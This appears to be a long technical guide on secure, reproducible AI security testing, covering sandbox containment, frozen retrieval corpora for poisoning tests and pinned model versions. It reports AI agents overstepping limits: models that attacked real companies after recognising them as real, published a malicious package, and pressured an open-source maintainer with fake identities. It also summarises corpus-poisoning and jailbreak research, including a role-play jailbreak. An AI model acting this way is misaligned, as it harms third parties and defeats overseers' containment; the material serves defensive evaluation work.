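After OpenAI disclosed its July breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), it reported three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. All three involved test environments run by Irregular and began with a wrong assumption about the network.

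The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, a common type in which the model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company had noticed.

In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining case, an internal research model broke into a company's application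 and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (training the models to behave as intended). The company has an interest in that reading, and its own evidence is mixed. In all four runs against the real website, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned itself into believing again that everything was simulated. Either way, none of the incidents could have happened without the open connection.

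Clearer instructions might well reduce the number of incidents, but they would not cut off the model's internet access. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in scope. According to Irregular, the instructions in the exercise with the matching name did include the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but a handful still went for the real domain.

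Irregular had checked the company name when it designed the exercise but missed the domain because it was not widely known. Several of its customers were affected, and each had to work out which of its earlier runs had used the faulty set-up, which requires good records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an OpenAI disclosure in which the model had also been told it was offline and a fictional name also matched a real domain.

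Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and found the three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before publication, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It acknowledges that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It has promised continuous monitoring of transcripts and stricter checks on outside evaluators, and planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Irregular has promised a white paper on good practice, including standards for internet access.

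### Why a clean pilot proves little

A team might hope to catch such a fault with a trial batch of runs. Anthropic's figures show how unlikely that is. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance that a pilot of 1,000 runs would show nothing is

(1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 0.96, or 96%.

At the rate Anthropic found, even a pilot of 10,000 runs would have about a 65% chance of recording no incidents. The team would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A pilot of 1,000 runs with no incidents would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is about 70 times the rate Anthropic found.

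Irregular puts the frequency at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. That figure covers a different set of runs, but the conclusion barely changes, because even at exactly 1 in 10,000, a pilot of 1,000 runs would include no cases about 90% of the time.

The real odds are probably worse than this calculation suggests. Four of the six runs came from the same exercise, so the risk was not spread evenly. A pilot that left out the three exercises involved could not have found these incidents, however many runs it included. Irregular adds that the models usually left the simulation after hundreds of turns, so a pilot with shortened runs would have ended before then. The six runs are also only those that the reviewers found.

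The misconfiguration was much easier to find than its consequences. While it lasted, the affected machines had an open connection whether or not the model used it, so one request from any of them to an outside server would have revealed the fault.

### Checking the boundary before each run

The help-desk team can make that request part of its start-up routine. After the harness builds the test environment, and before the assistant receives any input, a script tries every route out of the environment that the team can think of. The script runs on the same machine as the assistant's tools, with the same permissions, because a test from an administrator's laptop would check a different connection. The team also sets up a small server on the public internet, which should never receive traffic from the test environment.

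| Check | Expected result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Request a page from the team's outside server by name | The gateway blocks and logs it | The allowlist is not working |
| Request the same page by numerical address, in both the older (IPv4) and newer (IPv6) formats | The firewall blocks it | Traffic can bypass the gateway |
| Look up an unused name in a domain the team owns | No answer, and no query at the domain's own name server | Name lookups leave the environment |
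| Connect to the production mail server and document store | No route | The test network is joined to production |
| Have each tool contact the outside server | The tool fails | The tool runs outside the boundary |
| Fetch a known file from the local mirror | The file arrives | The network or the script is broken, so the failures above prove nothing |
| Trigger the stop mechanism during a download from the mirror | The download ends and a new one fails | The team cannot rely on the stop |

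The successful download matters as much as the failures, because a script with a typing error in every address would also report that all routes are closed. The team should check the outside server's log too, since a request can get out even if the reply does not get back. It should also confirm that the blocked attempts raised an alert. After the stop test, the harness rebuilds the environment and repeats the network checks.

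If the tester makes up a plausible outside address to receive the stolen memo, that address may already belong to someone. Internet standards reserve endings such as .example and .test, which nobody can register, but an assistant or a mail filter might treat them as obviously fake. A domain that the team has registered is more realistic and equally safe. The team should also look up the name of every invented company, person and product in the test documents, because a model given only a company's name may generate a likely web address for it.

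Irregular now recommends rechecking names before each run, because people register new domains all the time. The network needs rechecking too, because a routine update can reopen a port, and a tester may open a connection to fix a problem and forget to close it. Irregular's customers typically want thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours, and at that pace people would soon stop checking by hand. The harness should run the script automatically and block the run if any check fails.

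Such a script finds only the openings its writer thought of. It would easily have found Anthropic's open connection, but not an unknown flaw in the gateway. In a July 2026 case study, AISI used frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. This kind of search may find less obvious openings, but the searching model also needs containment.

### AISI's incident, where internet access was intended

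All of those checks could have passed in AISI's own incident the same month, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers one cyber evaluation in which it ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. AISI had also switched off the filters that model developers use to block misuse.

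In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions but admitted that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

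The virtual machines worked as intended, and no agent escaped the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. AISI had permitted the network traffic, but its permission covered far more than its purpose required. A mirror of the tools the agents needed would have served that purpose without giving them any way to contact third parties.

About 8% of AISI's runs included unsanctioned actions, almost 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review. The two rates are not directly comparable, because AISI counted attempts as well as successful intrusions and its runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some prompts were also misconfigured, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. A team therefore cannot assume that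 an incident rate from someone else's test applies to its own.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began. Staff then ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That is fast for a human response, but in the Anthropic incident, 15 systems ran Mythos 5's package in the about one hour it was online. If an agent can affect outsiders that quickly, the first response has to be automatic.

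AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it would resume them. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it reported that it had made all three, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most evaluation work:

- It has tightened control of internet access, which evaluators must now justify for each evaluation. Until then, AISI had used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations but not in these simulated networks.
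- It monitors evaluations while they run, with the aim of flagging or blocking actions outside the task.
- It has reassessed how it designs evaluations, on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task. This includes checking that the model can solve the task by the intended route.

AISI calls this the first phase of the work. Like Anthropic, it planned a review by METR. On 23 October, AISI published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 acted as it did.

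### What official guidance now asks

Two government publications from autumn 2026 deal directly with this kind of testing. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices. The title uses "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order tells US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

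The agencies recommend technical practices that closely match the layers described above. They advise giving agents only the access they need, using infrastructure only once where possible, limiting communication between agents, and sending any necessary network traffic through a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway. Testers should tell the agent clearly what is in scope and be able to block or end its activity quickly.

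The agencies also advise operators to design controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Operators should have both people and AI systems attack a control before relying on it, but they should use AI systems only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. According to The Vanguard USA, the practices on detection and recovery include planting canaries to reveal an agent that has gone beyond its limits. Operators should have a shutdown policy that also covers monitor failure. Before restarting agents, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work.

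The document is an imperfect fit for AI security tests because the agencies define a "control incident" as significant action by an agent that nobody instructed it to take, and they count an attacker's prompt injection as an instruction. If the help-desk assistant obeyed the planted guide and emailed a real outsider, the event would probably fall outside that definition, although it could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The TechRadar piece criticises this exclusion and the document's focus on organisations that train and test agents, which leaves out the outsiders whose systems those agents reach. The help-desk team can still use the technical practices, since a closed network blocks the email whether the agent acted on its own or on an attacker's instruction.

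The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. It covers tests of models and agents for cyber capability or for use in cyber defence, especially where they can run code, hold credentials or use a network, or where testers have reduced the model's safeguards. It mainly recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, limiting permissions, using short-lived credentials that the team can revoke quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which were the two barriers between Claude and the internet in Anthropic's incidents.

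Both publications address more dangerous tests than an attack on an office assistant that can only search, store information and send email. The help-desk team's assistant cannot run code, so the strongest host isolation would add little. A closed network and an automatic boundary check take very little effort, and they protect the team from the sort of mistake that two specialist companies failed to notice for about three months.

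American guidance is likely to change further. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice of 2 November, lists areas for future work that include updating its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents, new resources for model developers, and work on how to collect evidence.

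## Freezing the documents that a system retrieves

A closed network stops the help-desk test from reaching live systems, but the documents inside the test and the passages that reach the model can still change between runs. To compare this week's attack with last week's, the team needs a corpus snapshot, a frozen, identifiable copy of the documents and search index that the assistant retrieves from.

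### From a document to the model's input

The passages that ingestion software cuts from a document often overlap, so that a sentence near a cut appears whole in at least one of them. An embedding model then gives each passage its list of numbers, or vector. When an employee asks a question, the system turns the question into a vector too and scores every passage by how close the two vectors are:

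score(question, passage) = similarity(question vector, passage vector)

The usual measures are cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the vectors, and the dot product, which also takes their lengths into account.

Comparing a question with millions of passages one by one is slow, so large systems often use an approximate nearest-neighbour index. One common type, IVF, groups the vectors into clusters and searches only the clusters closest to the question. Another, HNSW, links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the question. Both are fast because they skip most of the collection, so they sometimes miss a passage that an exact search would find.

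Many systems also run a keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, and merge the two lists. Some add a re-ranker, a slower model that processes the question together with the best candidates and reorders them. The system then passes the top k passages to the language model, where k is a setting such as 5. A planted passage ranked just below the cut-off has no effect because the language model doesn't receive it.

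### An attack that stops working without a fix

In this invented example, the help-desk assistant uses a plain vector search with k = 5, and each document fits in a single passage. On Monday the planted guide ranks fifth for the VPN question. On Wednesday the IT department publishes two new pages, and both score higher than the guide.

| Document | Score | Rank on Monday | Rank on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
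| Download the VPN client | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| VPN on a Mac | 0.81 | 2 | 2 |
| VPN changes this spring (new) | 0.80 | – | 3 |
| Working from home | 0.79 | 3 | 4 |
| Replacing your laptop (new) | 0.77 | – | 5 |
| New starter checklist | 0.76 | 4 | 6 |
| VPN setup for new laptops (planted) | 0.74 | 5 | 7 |

The attack works in 30 of 100 runs on Monday and in none on Thursday, although the planted guide and its score are the same. If the team had also installed a new filter on Wednesday, it would probably have credited the filter. The assistant is as vulnerable as before, and the attack could start working again if somebody deletes two old pages or an employee words the question differently.

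In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) measured how much a growing collection displaces older results. They indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries and recorded the top 50 results for each. Then they added about 1,980 documents to the same index and repeated the queries. On average, about 80% of the original results were still in the top 50, and with one type of index the share ranged from 64% to 92% across queries. The remaining results always kept their relative order, as the older pages do in the table.

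That average is what you would expect from simple proportion. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection, so if they were as relevant as the old ones, they would take about a fifth of the places in the results. A company's documents change less evenly. When IT replaces its VPN software, it may publish a dozen pages about it in one week, and the results for the VPN question could change almost completely while the collection barely grows.

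Adding documents can also reorder the old results in keyword search, because BM25 gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, and new documents change which words are rare. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, added millions of general web pages to a collection of about 100,000. The share of relevant documents in BM25's top 100 rose from 4.7% to 8.0%, probably because the larger collection gave better estimates of how rare each word is. For the best embedding search, the share fell from 47.7% to 37.6% as new pages displaced old ones. If an assistant combines both kinds of search, new documents can therefore change its results both by altering word weights and by displacing old pages.

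### What a complete snapshot contains

A folder of documents with a date on it is not enough to recreate a search. The team has to save everything that affects which passages reach the model:

| Part | What to save | What could otherwise change |
|---|---|---|
| Source files | Every file and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents do | Somebody edits a page and nobody notices |
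| Access permissions | Who may read each document, and which groups the test users belong to | The test employee can no longer retrieve the guide or the memo |
| Splitting rules | The parsing software's version, passage length and overlap | The hidden paragraph ends up in a different passage from the VPN advice |
| Embedding model | The exact version and number format | Every score |
| Index | The built files, index type, build settings and random seed | An approximate search misses a passage it used to find |
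| Ranking | The value of k, the keyword settings, and the re-ranker's version and prompt | The order of passages near the cut-off |
| Caches | Their contents, or a rule to empty them before each run | The assistant reuses a search result from before the attack |

The embedding model matters most of these. Wang and colleagues gave three widely used models the same 5,000 documents and 100 queries, and used exact search so that only the model varied. On average, any two models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results. Upgrading the embedding model can therefore change an attack's result more than months of edits to the documents.

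A provider might also change a hosted embedding model without changing its name. The stored passages and the new questions would then have vectors from different models, and the scores comparing them would mean little. The team can catch this by saving the vector of one fixed sentence, then embedding that sentence again before each test and comparing the two vectors. Small differences from a new number format are less serious. When Wang and colleagues switched one model from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, its vectors moved by a distance of only about 0.0006, which should matter only when two passages are almost tied at the cut-off.

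Wang and colleagues found no random variation from approximate search, even though IVF starts its clustering from random positions and HNSW makes random choices as it builds its links. They built each type of index five times from identical vectors, using the open-source library FAISS, and every build returned the same documents in the same order. Spreading the search over four machines made no difference either. They say this disproves the common belief that approximate search is a main cause of variation between runs.

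The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the researchers fixed the random seeds and controlled the software. It shows that a careful team can remove the randomness, but a hosted database might add documents in parallel or reorganise its index in the background, without letting customers set a seed. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that repeated runs of a fixed configuration can still differ if any component with a random seed changes. Saving the built index and loading it before each run is safer than rebuilding it from the files.

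Even with a complete snapshot, a search is only sure to return the same passages if the query is the same. The tester can fix the employee's question, but the assistant writes its own query to find the salary memo, and the wording may vary from run to run. The harness should therefore log every query and its ranked list of results.

### Why PoisonedRAG separated retrieval from obedience

Corpus poisoning means planting text in a collection so that a system will retrieve it and behave as the attacker wants. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied a version in which the attacker plants false statements instead of instructions. For example, the attacker might want the system to name Tim Cook when somebody asks who runs OpenAI.

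They identified two conditions for a planted text. It must rank in the top k results for the target question (the retrieval condition), and it must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). They wrote each text in two parts to satisfy both. GPT-4 wrote a short passage asserting the false answer, and they put the target question in front of it to make the text as similar to the question as possible.

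They planted five such texts for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. Google's PaLM 2 model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. When they planted only the question, the search always found the texts, but the attack succeeded 3% of the time. When they planted only the false statements, 48% of the texts reached the top five, and success fell to 69%. Measuring retrieval as well as success showed why each version was weaker.

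### How to run a poisoning test

OWASP's procedure for RAG systems also tests retrieval before obedience. With a snapshot added, the help-desk test has six steps:

1. Load the clean snapshot, compare the file hashes and confirm that a few known queries return their known results.
2. Run the baseline queries before planting anything. These include the VPN question in several wordings and some unrelated questions. Save the ranked lists, the answers and the tool calls.
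3. Add the planted guide by a route that an attacker could realistically use, such as a wiki edit or an upload to a shared drive, and let the real ingestion software process it.
4. Repeat the queries from another employee's account and record where the planted passage ranks each time, whatever the model does with it.
5. Take the runs in which the passage reached the prompt, and count how often the assistant emailed the memo.
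6. Restore the documents, index, caches and agent memory, then repeat the baseline queries to confirm that the results match those from step 2.

The fourth and fifth steps split the attack success rate into two parts:

attack success rate = share of runs that retrieve the passage × share of those runs in which the assistant obeys

Suppose the passage reaches the prompt in 60 of 100 runs and the assistant obeys it in 30 of those 60. The success rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. A second assistant that always retrieves the passage and obeys it 30% of the time has the same rate. However, its owners would gain much more from changing the search than the first assistant's owners would.

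OWASP advises testers to include planted documents that may not rank first, because a re-ranker can promote unexpected passages. It also recommends querying the index directly with different users' credentials. If the index returns a passage that an employee isn't authorized to read, the test has failed, even if the model does not use the passage. AppSec Labs, a security consultancy, requires a rebuildable index for a poisoning test. Deleting the planted file afterwards is not a safe substitute for rebuilding the index, because copies could survive there or in a cache.

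Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, show how much skipping ingestion and putting the attack text straight into the model's input can distort the result. They tested attacks hidden in product descriptions and meant to make a shopping assistant recommend a particular product. Earlier studies had kept a ready-made list of retrieved products and swapped in the altered description. Such a "frozen context" differs from a corpus snapshot because it fixes the search results and so assumes that the attack text reaches the model.

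Yin and colleagues put the altered descriptions back into the collection, rebuilt the index and ran the search again. Of the products that had ranked tenth before the attack, only 79.9% stayed in the top ten, averaged over seven attacks and two search methods. The figure was 59.3% for a simple instruction to ignore the original task, because the extra text weakened the description's match with the query. But when they added a re-ranker to the frozen list, it moved many attacked products up, and the average success rate rose by 16.5 percentage points. A test that skips retrieval or re-ranking can therefore overstate or understate the danger.

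The baseline queries matter because a system sometimes gives the attacker's claim without an attack. *ToxicRAG* (2026) counts a success only if the system's answer before the poisoning lacked that claim. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) run every question four times, using clean and poisoned documents, each with and without a defence.

On one set of 100 questions with a single planted passage each, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses both with and without a defence called TrustRAG. The defence had removed it from 20 responses and introduced it in 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read those 20 new cases and found that only 6 endorsed the false answer, while the other 14 mentioned it to question or reject it. TrustRAG also produced 12 more matches on the clean documents, which contained no planted text. Without the clean runs, a tester could easily have blamed such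 matches on an attack.

### The same attacks in a fuller collection

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks and 7 defences under common conditions. They used 100 target questions for each category of attack, chose questions for which the system did not give the attacker's answer on its own, and ran each test five times. They also repeated the attacks after adding more texts with the correct answers, first a medium number and then a large one. These are the success rates for four of the attacks on the Wikipedia questions that Zou and colleagues had used, with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

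| Attack | Original collection | Medium addition | Large addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the search model | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Prompt injection, with access to the search model | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, designed to make each planted text count | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| JamInject, which tries to make the system refuse to answer | 85% | 3% | 2% |

Adding correct texts to the collection lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate by 59 percentage points, even though the model and the attacks stayed the same. The correct texts displaced planted texts from the top five results and gave the model evidence against any that remained. Zhang and colleagues chose the additions to answer the target questions, so ordinary growth of the collection would usually have a smaller effect. The additions also changed the ranking of the attacks, so a team that tested only the original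 collection would have underestimated CorruptRAG-AK relative to prompt injection.

PoisonedRAG's 62% success rate on the original collection is also far below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to different model settings, which they could not check directly because PaLM 2 was no longer available. The two studies also used different similarity measures and scoring methods. Their retrieval scores were the same, however, at 0.96 out of 1, so the difference probably arose after the search. Narrowing it down this far was possible only because both studies published retrieval scores as well as success rates.

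Newer papers often report retrieval results separately. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures whether planted text enters the top k, and *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) reports changes in ranking quality alongside attack success. Low retrieval rates are only partly reassuring, since an attacker can write a document that is more likely to be retrieved. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), a single optimised text could consistently take over the tested systems, including those that used tools, once it was retrieved.

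The team should save the planted documents along with the clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that the performance of published filters depends heavily on how the poisoned texts are written. PoisonedRAG copies the target question into every planted text, which makes the texts easy to spot. Filters that had seemed excellent missed far more planted texts when the question wasn't copied in. A filter's score can therefore change when a tester rewrites the attack, even if the clean documents stay the same.

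### Freezing part of the web

The owner of an assistant that searches the web cannot freeze the collection it searches, because pages change and the search company can alter its ranking at any time. Live search is realistic, but *CAFE* (2026) notes that the changing system behind it limits controlled and reproducible evaluation.

Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus to solve this problem. It tests research ability, not security, but it shows what a fixed collection makes possible. They started with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web searching. An OpenAI model looked for pages that supported each answer, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and adding to it. This left 830 questions. To add misleading pages, Chen and colleagues split each question into simpler ones and saved pages that Google returned for them. The fixed collection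 contains 100,195 documents.

A fixed document set lets researchers change only the search method. In one such test, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with an embedding search. The older GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% with BM25 and 35.4% with the embedding search, but 93.5% when it was given all the supporting documents. Most of GPT-4.1's failures therefore came from not finding the evidence, which a test on the live web could not have shown. A security team can use a fixed web collection in the same way to find out whether an agent resisted a malicious page or never opened it.

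*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) lets agents explore the BrowseComp-Plus files with ordinary command-line tools instead of an index. A snapshot for such an agent would need to preserve file names, folders and tool versions, because these affect what the agent finds.

Live search can also return material about the test itself. If a benchmark's questions and answers are online, an agent may find the answers and score well without solving the problem. In a security test, the agent might find an article about the attack, recognise the planted page and refuse to obey it. The team would then overestimate how well the agent resists attacks that nobody has written about. Earlier runs can also leave traces, such as one agent's public messages in AISI's July 2026 incident.

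A frozen collection prevents new leaks, but it may already contain old ones if the team gathered it after the test became public. The team should search it for distinctive phrases from the questions, answers and attack texts, and remove any pages that reveal them. If a test has to use the live web, the harness should save every page the agent opens so that someone can later check where an answer came from. Neither measure helps if the model learned the answers during training.

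### When the collection has to change

Snapshots go out of date, sometimes by years. *CORE*, a November 2026 paper on search agents, still uses the BrowseComp-Plus documents from 2025 and a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 November 2023. Old snapshots are fine for comparing two agents on the same material, but they are a poor guide to whether a planted document would reach an assistant today. When the help-desk team takes a new snapshot, it should run the same attacks on the old and new versions to see how much of any difference in results comes from the documents.

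The team can also check whether production would still retrieve the guide without planting anything in production. If the assistant uses only vector search, the team runs the VPN question against the live index, notes the fifth result's score, and calculates the planted passage's score separately. In the invented example, the fifth result scores 0.77 on Thursday and the guide scores 0.74, so production would not retrieve the guide. This shortcut does not work with a re-ranker, which may put a lower-scoring passage first.

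Some weaknesses appear only when the collection changes. If a manager withdraws an employee's access to the salary memo, the document store may apply the change at once while the search index keeps the old permission until its next update. OWASP recommends checking that a deletion, correction or new restriction also takes effect in the index and in any cache. AppSec Labs points out that a cache that matches questions only by their wording can give one user's answer to another. Splitting documents can also separate a passage from the record of who may read it.

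To test these weaknesses, the team needs changes it can repeat exactly. It starts from the snapshot and runs a script that makes each change at a set time. For example, the script can add the memo, let an employee retrieve it, remove that employee's access and then ask the same question every minute. The team measures how long the memo takes to disappear from the search results, the cache and the assistant's answers. To test continuous ingestion, the script can replay a week of recorded additions and edits in their original order, with the planted document among them. The team can then compare the index updated step by step with one built from scratch from the final files.

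A snapshot of the documents can show whether a filter blocks a known attack under fixed conditions. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) concluded from three case studies that teams can validate a RAG system only while it is in operation, which is too strong for a security test. But the team still needs to watch what the live assistant retrieves, because no test script will include every document that employees add or every question they ask.

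## Fixing the model version and its settings

Even when the documents are frozen, the model that reads them can change without the help-desk team knowing. In the earlier example, the team could not tell whether its new system prompt had caused the drop in successful attacks, because its harness called the model by a name that the provider could point to a different model. Pinning the model removes most of that doubt, as long as the name refers to a fixed version and the team also fixes the model's settings.

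### Version identifiers and aliases

A provider releases each version of a model as a snapshot with a fixed set of weights (the numbers the model learned in training). The identifier claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 contains the snapshot's date and always refers to that snapshot. The shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that points to the most recent snapshot of that version. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release.

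According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, model names from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, have no date but refer to a single fixed snapshot. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that these undated names are aliases.

OpenAI's *Changelog* lists several model names whose underlying model changes. In January 2026 the company redirected gpt-realtime-mini from its October 2025 snapshot to the December one. gpt-5.6 points to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of a family of three models. chat-latest follows whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated it on 7 October and 24 November 2026. The team has to look up each name in the provider's documentation, because the form of a name doesn't reliably show whether the model behind it can change.

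### The rest of the configuration

The same model can resist an attack under one configuration and give in under another. The help-desk team should save all of these:

| Setting | What to save | How it could change the help-desk result |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The full text, including any date or user details that software inserts | A new sentence tells the assistant to distrust instructions in documents |
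| Sampling | Temperature, and any limit on which words the software may draw | A higher temperature makes unlikely actions more frequent |
| Output length | The maximum length of a response | The response ends before the assistant finishes the email |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model may reason before it answers | The model notices the hidden instruction, or works out how to follow it |
| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and accepted inputs | A description says the email tool is for internal addresses only |
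| Permissions | What the assistant may read and whom it may email | The assistant cannot open the salary memo |
| Filters | Versions and thresholds, for inputs and outputs | A filter blocks the email after the model has written it |
| Routing and fallback | The rules for switching models, and the model that answered each call | A weaker model takes over when the main one is busy |
| Service | The provider, region and type of API | The same model runs on different hardware or software |

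The team should write out each setting's value even when it matches the default, because defaults change. OpenAI set GPT-5's default reasoning effort to medium, GPT-5.1's to none and GPT-5.5's to medium again. A harness that left the setting blank would have run GPT-5.1 without reasoning and the other two with it. Some settings can't be changed. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, so the team can only record that it used the provider's value.

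Reasoning effort can have a large effect on safety. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to safety questions looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

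Kaplan did not test prompt injection, and Qwen3.5-9B was the only reasoning model in the experiment, so the result does not predict how the help-desk assistant would behave. It is still a good reason to test the setting that production uses. A company that turns reasoning down to save money cannot rely on a test at full effort. Kaplan recommends testing both ways.

Routing needs particular care in a security test because the attacks themselves may trigger it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, notes that OpenAI's router moves especially sensitive ChatGPT conversations to reasoning models, and that researchers cannot test this automatically at scale. The audit also found that the chat interface and the API behaved dramatically differently, although OpenAI presents them as the same model or very close to it. A team that tests through the API should therefore be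 cautious about applying its results to the chat product.

### What happened to GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, showed how far an attack's success can shift between two versions of a model with the same public name. They wrote 100 questions that a model should not answer directly, such as requests for harmful advice, and labelled every response by hand. They then repeated the questions with a popular jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training. This one, called AIM, asked the model to play an unfiltered and amoral chatbot. These are the shares of questions that each version answered:

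| Model and prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, AIM jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, AIM jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

Suppose a company installed a jailbreak filter in May 2023 and called GPT-4 by a name that OpenAI later redirected to a newer version. The company could have credited the filter with a 47-point drop that came from OpenAI's update.

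Random variation does not explain differences that large. The researchers gave each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers between runs and the June version changed 7.0%, while 27% of the answers differed between March and June.

Most of the criticism concerned a different part of the paper, a test of whether GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the test included only primes. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so the apparent collapse in accuracy was a change in how the model guessed. They argued that all the paper's findings were consistent with changed behaviour and gave no evidence of lost capability.

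A later version of the paper, which uses 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, only partly supports the critics. The June version of the model called about 99% of the numbers composite, which is guessing. But the March version got most numbers of both kinds right, and accuracy still fell from 84% in March to 51% in June.

The coding test in the same paper better illustrates the critics' distinction. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code despite an instruction to return only code. Once the researchers removed the marks, the share rose from 52% to 70%, so the model had become better at programming.

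An attack success rate measures behaviour, so this criticism barely affects the jailbreak figures. However, those figures rest on one widely shared jailbreak, which OpenAI may have trained the June version to recognise. The models are also long obsolete. The study compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side, so pinning would have protected a team from the change, but it does not protect against changes in how the provider runs a snapshot.

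### Changes behind a pinned name

Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model identifier, but it may still change the serving infrastructure, including the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers and the code that selects each word. It warns that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. The differences may not be minor in a security test, because safety classifiers are designed to catch the kind of input that testers send.

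In August and early September 2025, three faults in this infrastructure made some of Claude's responses worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a configuration mistake occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
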